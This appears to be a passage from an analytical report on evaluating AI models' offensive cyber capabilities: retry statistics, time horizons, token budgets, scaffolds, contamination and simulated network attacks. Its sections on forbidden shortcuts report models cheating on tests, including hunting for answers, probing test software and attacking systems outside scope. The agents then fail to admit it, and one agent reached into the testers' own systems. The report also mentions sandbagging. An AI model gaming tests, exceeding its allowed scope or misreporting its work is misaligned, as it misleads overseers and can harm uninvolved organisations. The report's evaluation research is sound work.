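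Different models and scaffolds tend to solve different tasks, so an attacker who can rent several models can gain from trying them all as well as from repeating attempts with one. The best single model in the main CyberGym comparison reproduced 17.9 per cent of the flaws, while all the models together reproduced 27.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in four scaffolds. The scaffolds had similar scores, but together they reproduced nearly twice as many flaws as the best one alone.

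### When an attacker can try again

Whether the higher figure matters depends on where the attempts take place. An attacker who wants to exploit a flaw in a widely used program can install the program on his own computer and let an agent try repeatedly for a week without anyone noticing. Each failure uses only computing time. He also needs an easy way to tell success from failure, such as checking whether the program crashed. US AISI and UK AISI use the at-least-once measure for tasks where a user can check the result efficiently.

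The company's live server is another matter. Every failed attempt there can set off an alarm, lock an account or prompt someone to install the missing update. Suppose that each failure gets the intruder noticed and shut out with probability d, and that he otherwise keeps trying. His chance of getting in first is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success (p = 0.3) and the company notices no failures (d = 0), the attacker eventually gets in. His chance falls to about 81 per cent if the company notices one failure in ten, 46 per cent if it notices half, and 30 per cent if it notices every one, the same as for a single attempt. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are not independent, but the example shows how much a company gains from noticing failures even when it can't prevent the first try.

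A criminal may also attack a thousand companies once each. Even a success rate of a few per cent is useful to him, and detection at one company protects the others only if somebody warns them.

Even a single-attempt score can reflect a fair amount of retrying. In CyberGym, one attempt can run to 100 steps, during which the agent may submit an input, revise it based on the error message and resubmit it. Zhang and colleagues likewise did not penalize failed commands in Cybench, apart from limiting the number of turns. This is realistic when an attacker is working on a copy of the software, but against a monitored server, most of a single attempt would be a series of failures that defenders could notice.

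### Partial credit

A score of 1 or 0 doesn't show how far an agent got. A model that does the first half of a task well scores the same as one that makes no progress, so models are hard to tell apart when most of them fail most tasks. Cybench therefore also divides its tasks into a series of questions. The MOTP task has five, starting with which file contains the login details and ending with the flag.

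In the example that Zhang and colleagues give, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, scoring 80 per cent. It missed the question asking which file contained the flaw in the code check, but the next question named that file. The questions therefore help the model as well as measure its progress, and GPT-4o went on to capture a flag that it could not reach without them. A person working with the model might give similar help, but an agent working alone would not get it.

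The choice of measure also changes which model ranks first. In single attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most tasks without guidance (17.5 per cent), and GPT-4o solved the most with guidance (also 17.5 per cent). The model o1-preview answered the largest share of questions (46.8 per cent) but solved only 10 per cent of the tasks without guidance.

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measures partial progress without giving the agent hints. The agent attacks a practice machine uninterrupted, and a language model then compares its log with a list of checkpoints from published solutions, such as finding a password or getting a first foothold. The researchers had first checked the language model's marking against that of humans. The best of the ten models tested reached 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average.

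The paper concludes that current agents "remain limited", but its choice of models largely explains this result. It excluded models above a certain price to keep costs down, which is reasonable for a university but makes the results a poor basis for claims about the best models of 2026. Adding up checkpoints is also a problem because each counts the same, although the last may be much harder than the others. An agent that reaches half the checkpoints has not carried out half an attack in any useful sense. Partial credit is most informative when a person could take over from the point the agent reached.

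### From success rates to time horizons

Success rates on different task sets can't be compared, and a set stops being useful once models solve all of it. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a stated probability. It doesn't depend on the task set in the same way a success rate does.

To estimate it, testers need a human time for each task and the model's success rate on each. They then fit a curve. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and the usual choice is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100 per cent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is

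P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where h and β come from the data. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the probability is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. β describes how steeply success falls. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are (h/t)ᵝ. With β = 1, a task twice as long has half the odds.

An 80 per cent chance means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)ᵝ = 4 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon, h / 4^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon when β = 1, and a sixteenth when β = 0.5, where success falls off more slowly. With β = 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of an hour has an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes, so a horizon reported without its percentage is ambiguous.

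AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its worked example, with an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes. If β were 1, the model's 50 per cent horizon would be 64 minutes, and it would succeed about 20 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert a little over four hours. AISI says the 16-minute figure applies only to tasks like those in its narrow suite, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose this low limit to keep results comparable over time.

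### Doubling times

AISI fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizons take to double. Its estimate was eight months in November 2025. By February 2026 it was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived.

The difference in doubling time has a large effect on the horizon. If the horizon starts at 16 minutes and doubles every 8 months, it reaches about 45 minutes after one year and just over two hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it reaches about 94 minutes after one year and just over nine hours after two. These calculations extrapolate a trend across successive new models, since Sonnet 4.5 itself will not improve. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

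A trend based on a small number of models could easily depend on one of them, so AISI recalculated it leaving out each model in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which in the example would put the horizon after one year between about 84 and 122 minutes. Results from METR, a non-profit research organisation that measures horizons on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. METR's tasks are different, so this is fairly good support for the speed of the trend, but the two series are not independent because they cover many of the same models.

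### How AISI ran out of tasks

In May 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both of its earlier trend curves, but it could not determine how far above.

The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A time horizon can be located on the fitted curve only if the suite includes tasks at which the model starts to fail. If the model hardly fails on any task, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200 hours. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons.

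Data on how long humans take is also scarcest for the longest tasks. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks. For the rest, it relies on experts' estimates, which may be too high or too low. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

Six tasks would be too few even with perfect timings. Models often solve a given task either always or never, as o1 did on Cybench. Suppose a model could reliably solve 80 per cent of all possible eight-hour tasks and none of the others. A tester who wrote six eight-hour tasks would see it solve all six about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The tester would need more tasks to discover the model's failures, because running the same six ten times each would give the same result.

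The jump is still striking. On the 4.7-month trend, going from a 16-minute horizon to a 12-hour one would take a little over two years. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and about eight months later AISI had a model that failed none of the long tasks. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time on these tasks, which would make the jump look larger than it was. AISI has not concluded whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It is now building harder tests and putting more weight on simulated networks such as The Last Ones.

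### What a horizon does not predict

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a human. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in far less time.

A time horizon also doesn't show which tasks a model can do, because human time is only a rough guide to difficulty for a machine. AISI calls such measures inexact for this reason. In the o1 test, none of the five models succeeded in more than 40 per cent of tries at either of two Cybench tasks that human teams had solved in nine minutes. On all ten tries, o1 solved a cryptography task with a first solve time of 42 minutes, but it never solved another with a time of 29 minutes. Similarly, in AISI's figures, GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the time on the tier labelled expert but almost never on the longest tasks. If both results come from the same tasks under similar limits, the model's remaining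 failures are mostly due to something other than task length.

Time horizons from different sources are not interchangeable, so plotting them on one chart would produce a meaningless trend. Cybench's 11 minutes in 2024 was the fastest team's time in a contest, while AISI's 16 minutes is the time of an expert working on the task.

Skill on one kind of task also carries over unevenly to others. Models specially trained to repair software reproduced at most 2 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), most of them at the company Alias Robotics, found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models scored about 70 per cent on questions of security knowledge but 20 to 40 per cent in contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time. These percentages are for 2025 models. AISI's narrow suite has no opponents, so a time horizon measured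 on it does not predict how a model would perform in a contest with them.

Success rates differ most between these tasks and ordinary software in which nobody has planted a flaw. In September 2026 the security-testing company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on both. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated tasks at least once. On real software and hardware, it had a success rate of 63 per cent on the easy challenges and 39 per cent on the hard ones, and it solved none in the top class.

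## Why a score can understate or overstate a model

Even on isolated tasks, a score can misrepresent what a model can do. It is too low when testers give the model poor tools, stop it too early or use a version that refuses to help. It is too high when the model gets the flag without doing the hacking the testers intended. Published results contain large errors in both directions, sometimes within a single test.

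### Poor tools

In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, which added tasks on memory errors to its earlier set of harmful requests. The model received the source code of a small program and had to reply at once with a single input that would make the program misbehave. It could not run the program, and the answer format allowed no reasoning. Some tasks involved buffer overflows, in which an input too long for its allotted memory overwrites neighbouring data. Each task was scored from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. The best model averaged 0.05 on the buffer overflow tasks, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

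Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) got an average of 1.00 on the same type of task with GPT-4 Turbo, one of the models Meta had tested. They worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for zero-days, and thought Meta's format made the tasks unrealistically hard. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, let a model make a guess, test it and correct it, as a human researcher does. The model could look up parts of the source code, run scripts, watch the program in a debugger and submit an input for automatic checking, within 16 steps.

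| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's set-up, repeated by Google | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from the scaffold, since one try with Naptime scored far higher than the best of 20 tries without it. The scaffold did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.21 in 20 tries with Naptime and 0.19 without. But weaker models did poorly partly because the instructions did not mention that the model had to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

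These small programs always contain a flaw and always receive input in the same way. Much of the two researchers' own work is finding the right place to look, so they did not conclude that models were ready to replace them.

InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school hacking tasks, has a similar history. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in 2023. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 later solved 24 of 81, and EnIGMA, a scaffold with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. At the end of 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported 81 of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*. Their agent was fairly simple. It could see everything it had done so far, had up to 30 turns, wrote down a thought before each command and made a plan partway through. They also installed the programs that earlier agents had tried to use and found missing.

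Some of their runs used the same model with different scaffolds. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks in ten tries with roughly the original scaffold, and 79 in five tries with the new one. Undoing any single change to the finished scaffold reduced the number of tasks solved by only two to eight, so the gain came from many small repairs. The 95 per cent score excludes 15 tasks, most of which needed websites that no longer worked. Counting all 15 as failures would lower the score to 81 of 100, still well above EnIGMA's 72.

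No scaffold is neutral. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) gives an example from outside hacking. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, run models on a deliberately plain scaffold to make comparisons fairer, while developers tune scaffolds to their own models. A shared scaffold is better for finding out which of two models is stronger, but a tuned one is better for finding out how much a determined attacker could get from a model.

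### Small token budgets

A model with a good scaffold can still score low if the testers stop it too soon. This mattered less until late 2025, because many models got stuck early and mostly kept making the same mistakes when given more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, and gained more from it than older ones. AISI and Irregular had each rerun part of their private tests with much larger limits, 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

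Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(T) = a + b log₂ T

Here S is the success rate, T is the number of tokens, and a and b are fitted to the data. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so b would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. The formula can hold only over a limited range, since no success rate exceeds 100 per cent.

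These budgets are large but not expensive. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which a criminal could easily afford. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five works, each success costs $50. On hard tasks, the cost per success falls at first as the budget grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed. It later rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker trying to save money would therefore stop near the lowest point, but a tester who wants to find the limit of a model's ability has to use a larger budget.

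AISI may not have found that limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) analysed five attempts by each of ten models at 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, and all ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens. However, they counted a rate as still rising if it gained as little as one percentage point for every tenfold increase in the token budget, so some of the curves may be nearly flat. The scaffold also reported whether each submitted flag was correct and let the models continue if it wasn't. That is fairly realistic for hacking, where intruders usually know whether they have got in, but less so for work that nobody can easily check. On a set of medical questions, much larger budgets added only about 0.3 points.

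Time horizons also change with the token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the 80 per cent horizon of the best models is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens, the budget AISI uses for its long-term trend, and about 14 hours at 50 million. The longer figure is partly an extrapolation, since AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. A larger budget should lengthen the horizon, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that the tokens needed grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need between 5 and 10 times as many tokens.

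The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models from the past year, AISI's trend is about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a trend 60 per cent steeper would make it double about every 2.9 months. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget increasingly understates their improvement over earlier models.

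### Refusals and broken tools

An automatic grader gives a refusal the same zero as a failed attack, so developers sometimes give testers a version of the model without safeguards. OpenAI gave METR both the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, according to METR (2026). Testers who have only the released model need to read the transcripts, the records of what the agent wrote and did, to tell the two apart. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool use as well as real failures.

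A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting it.

### What a failure can prove

If an agent carries out an attack and nobody finds that it took a shortcut, the model can do that task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with one scaffold, one budget and one set of instructions. The best result without a shortcut is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, and other testers may raise it. For example, others improved on Meta's pessimistic result on buffer overflows after two months.

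A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill if larger token budgets have stopped helping, if several teams have tried their own scaffolds, and if the transcripts show the agent misunderstanding the problem rather than struggling with its tools. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

Developers nevertheless rely on failed tests when they argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, sets out what such an argument would require. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, and is an established practice in aviation and nuclear energy. The template covers one part of a safety case, the inability argument,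 in which the developer argues that the model cannot do a certain harmful thing "even absent any safeguards". The argument has four steps.

1. Identify the easiest ways in which the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In one example, a model lets a person without expertise find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure as well as a security apprentice could.
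2. Choose test tasks to stand in for the attack, such as CTF tasks, and give evidence that performance on them is a good guide to performance in the real world.
3. Decide how to run the tests, for instance with the model alone or with people who use it.
4. Show that the model does not raise the attacker to the next level of skill on those tasks, and that the testing followed best practice.

The developer must also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. An obvious one would be that the model's success rate was still rising at the budget tested. Goemans and colleagues also require monitoring after release and a plan for revising the case, to deal with new kinds of attack that nobody can test in advance. They note that this is harder for an open-weight model because its developer cannot withdraw it.

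They offer the template as a proof of concept and accept that some of its claims could turn out false. Its second step seems the hardest to satisfy because CTF tasks leave out so much of an intrusion. The apprentice example would now be difficult to use for a leading model, since such models solve all the basic tasks in AISI's suite. The template remains more useful for weaker models.

### Tasks the model has seen before

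A model can score too high because its training data contained the tasks or their solutions, a problem known as contamination. Turtayev and colleagues suspected it when an agent that got stuck started submitting flags from unrelated tasks. They told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right. Seven of those came within one or two turns, which suggests that the tasks were easy. In another case, the agent visited a website that belonged to a different task. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the task set, but believed that the improvement from better scaffolds was real. The GPT-4o comparison supports that belief, because the model had memorized the same material under both scaffolds, although a better scaffold may also make memorized material easier to use.

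Comparing scores on old and new tasks is one way to estimate how much contamination raises a score. In *CTFusion*, a paper cited in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), agents solved 14.4 per cent of the tasks in a published set but 6.3 per cent in live contests. The live tasks may also have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Access to a search engine raised one agent's score from about 13 to 24 per cent, and several of its flags came from solutions people had posted online.

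Private tasks help only if they are new, since a secret copy of a well-known puzzle would offer little protection. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* says the company's designers avoid overlap with public challenges.

### Faulty tasks

The Naptime study also contains an example of an inflated score. Meta's set included "advanced memory corruption" tasks, in which the model had to make a program crash. The top score rose from 0.24 in Meta's test to 0.76 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the programs had a second, much easier way to crash, which Meta had not intended. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. The better scaffold had revealed skill that Meta's test missed, but it had also let the model gain more from the unintended crash.

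### Forbidden shortcuts

Agents also break the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as pursuing a goal in a way the task should not permit, through an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Common forms were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer.

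AISI had a language model read the record of every run and mark attempts to cheat. All five models in the study tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
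| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The order of neighbouring models in this table means little. GPT-5.4's rate, based on 475 runs, has a margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way, and more if runs on the same task tend to have similar results. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability.

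The rates count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so subtracting them from a model's score would be a mistake. The true rates may also be higher, because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. AISI's staff read transcripts before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated those results. However, staff can only catch the kinds of cheating they would recognise in a transcript.

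Asking the models afterwards is not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87 per cent of the cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent.

In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The agent ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but test agents were later found to have reached the systems of real organisations.

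### Where the flags came from

AISI's study does not show how many successful runs in the wider field involve no hacking. Milner and colleagues tried to measure this by running six leading models on 240 tasks from four sets, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, making 1,435 attempts in total. They then used two other runs of language models to judge where each flag first appeared and whether the agent had carried out an attack before that. Human security researchers checked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that none had.

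The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9 per cent of these, the record showed an attack on the target. For another 10.9 per cent, the agent worked out the flag by reasoning and a person confirmed the steps. The remaining 16.2 per cent had neither kind of support. In 151 of those cases, the flag was exposed and the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 involved a remembered flag or a published solution. The unsupported share ranged from 8.6 per cent in the CTFTiny set to 31.0 per cent in Cybench.

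An exposed flag is mostly the fault of whoever built the task. A real intruder would also use passwords found in an open file, but finding them does not measure skill at exploitation. A model that remembers how somebody solved a task can carry out the attack itself, and the record will look as if the model had worked it out, so the low count for remembered flags does not show that contamination is rare.

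Every model's score falls by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points if only flags with an executed attack count. Milner and colleagues give these figures as per cent, but only percentage points fit the totals, because 27 per cent of the recovered flags lacked such an attack. The rule seems too strict, since reasoning is a legitimate way to solve a cipher. If flags derived by reasoning also count, the average fall is about 12 points. The models' ranking also changes, so the error does not cancel out when people compare them.

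Two of the cases that Milner and colleagues describe in detail began with a broken task. In one, the agent could not reach the target website, so it found the contest organisers' published solution and took the flag from it. In the other, the agent could not download the program it needed, remarked that the challenge was well known and produced the right flag. An agent that followed the rules would have scored zero on both. A broken task therefore understates the skill of agents that follow the rules and overstates the skill of those that don't, which is a good reason to fix the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

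However, the study stopped each attempt after three dollars of spending, so its results may well understate what the agents could do.

### Three time horizons for one model

When testers detect a shortcut, they still have to decide how to count it. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks that are not about hacking. The set has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the task.

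| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs can produce very different results depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if they are excluded and 70 per cent if they count as successes. Its 50 per cent horizon would then be shorter than this task, equal to it or longer than it, respectively. Only a few tasks are long enough to determine a strong model's horizon, so a handful of these scoring decisions can change it substantially.

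Each rule for scoring cheats has a weakness. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task properly if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, but it may cheat mostly when it is stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is enormous. Counting cheats as successes measures the model's ability to get a passing mark, even without solving the task properly.

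METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests partly on results that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI had the right to review the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### What a result needs to state

A result such as "the model solved 40 per cent of the tasks" cannot be interpreted on its own. AISI noted in March 2026 that some organisations report the limits they set, but that reporting is inconsistent. A reader needs at least the following details.

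- Budget: the limit on tokens, turns, time or money for each attempt, and whether success was still rising at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing models at equal budgets.
- Scaffold: the tools, instructions and internet access, whether the agent learns that an answer is wrong, and how much work went into elicitation.
- Attempts: the number of tries at each task, and whether the score is pass@1 or pass@k.
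- Safeguards: whether they were on, and how many runs ended in a refusal.
- Transcript checks: who or what read the records, how many they read, and how the score changes if shortcuts count differently.

Suppose two reports each give a success rate of 40 per cent. In the first, the testers allowed 2 million tokens, success was still rising when they stopped, and staff read every successful run and excluded those that used shortcuts. That model can probably do better than 40 per cent. In the second, the testers allowed 50 million tokens, success had stopped rising, and nobody read the transcripts. The true figure could well be lower than 40 per cent, because some of the successes may have been shortcuts.

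## Simulated attacks on whole networks

An agent can do well on isolated tasks and still fail to get through a network, because most stages of an intrusion depend on what it achieved earlier. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, are used to test whether an agent can get through. No model had completed one of AISI's ranges before April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected range in every run that finished.

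### Why a chain is harder than its steps

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a single failure ends the run, and an agent completes each step independently with probability p. The agent then completes the whole attack with probability p³².

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

An agent whose success rate per step improves from 90 to 95 per cent still fails in about four runs out of five. Improving that rate from 95 to 99 per cent raises the share of runs it completes from 19 to 72 per cent. A sudden jump in completed runs can therefore result from steady improvement in the underlying skills.

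Real attacks don't fit this formula well, partly because agents can retry failed steps. If an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step gets one independent retry per step, its chance per step rises to 99 per cent (1 − 0.1²), and it completes 72 per cent of runs instead of 3 per cent. A network may also have several routes to the same machine, so one blocked route need not end the attack.

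Retrying doesn't help an agent that lacks a skill it needs. Suppose a model is certain to complete 31 of the 32 steps but has only a 30 per cent chance of completing the other, however often it retries. It completes 30 per cent of runs, the same as a model that is 96.3 per cent reliable at every step. Unlike that model, it could reach nearly 100 per cent by learning one skill.

An agent can also cause its own later failures. Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench*, which tests models on complete attack scenarios, in response to this problem. Irregular says models that handle single tasks well commonly fail when they have to put tasks in order, follow a branching plan, or fix errors they caused. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. That seems backwards, because a test that misses these failures makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

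In an April 2025 contest, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, but humans did far better on the final, multi-step challenges. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports these figures from Hack The Box, which ran the contest and was launching a product for testing agents.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

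AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The security company SpecterOps helped design and build them, according to a note of thanks from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. It planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in sequence. The agent starts with initial access to the network. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

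Because few runs reach the end, AISI also counts completed steps on The Last Ones and groups them into nine milestones.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completed run of The Last Ones in April 2026. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the budget it uses for its long-term trend on isolated tasks. Mythos Preview completed theırange in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

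Three complete runs of 32 steps account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard and any failure had ended the run, a model that finished 30 per cent of the time would have averaged about 12 steps in its failed runs. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that some of the later steps were harder than the early ones.

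In May, AISI reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the Cooling Tower range made up of ordinary office computing and never reached the industrial machinery, so testers can infer little from its failure about its skill with that machinery. This is a general weakness of using long chains of steps as tests, because when a model fails at an early step, testers learn nothing about how it would have handled the later ones.

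Older models did much worse. The chart of completed steps in The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* shows GPT-4o levelling off early, while the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. AISI gave GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 only 10 million tokens per run, so they can be compared fairly with the newest models only up to that point. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

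By July the range was almost too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which put open-weight models roughly seven months behind on this test. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, has since completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

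Costs varied far more than results. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Opus run, but the extra attempts would help only if DeepSeek sometimes reached the end of the attack.

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten runs do not mean that a model's true success rate is 30 per cent. A model that succeeds 20 or 50 per cent of the time could easily produce the same result. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. One method suited to small samples is the Wilson interval. If s is the share of runs that succeeded and n is the number of runs, the 95 per cent interval contains every true rate p for which

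|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

The right-hand side is the largest gap that chance would normally produce between the observed share and the true rate. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 11 to 60 per cent, and for 6 in 10 it is about 31 to 83 per cent.

These intervals overlap between 31 and 60 per cent, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could have the same true success rate. A direct comparison can show a clear difference even when two intervals overlap slightly, but here it is also inconclusive. The two versions succeeded in nine of their twenty combined runs. If those nine successes had been distributed at random among the runs, one version or the other would have had at least six of them about 37 per cent of the time.

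The Last Ones alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. Cooling Tower strengthens the case, since the newer version completed it three times and no earlier model had completed it. AISI reasonably concludes that a developer can noticeably improve a model without releasing a new one, so a test result applies to the version tested.

AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, but others give the count as 2 of 10. The two counts may come from different batches of runs, and they don't meaningfully conflict. A model with a true success rate of 25 per cent would score exactly 2 of 10 about 28 per cent of the time and exactly 3 of 10 about 25 per cent of the time. So few runs are also not enough to rank GPT-5.5 above or below the April version of Mythos Preview on this range.

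These intervals reflect only variation between runs on the same network. More runs on The Last Ones would narrow them but would not show whether the model would do as well on a different network, which is the bigger uncertainty. AISI had only two ranges to test on.

### Zero Energy

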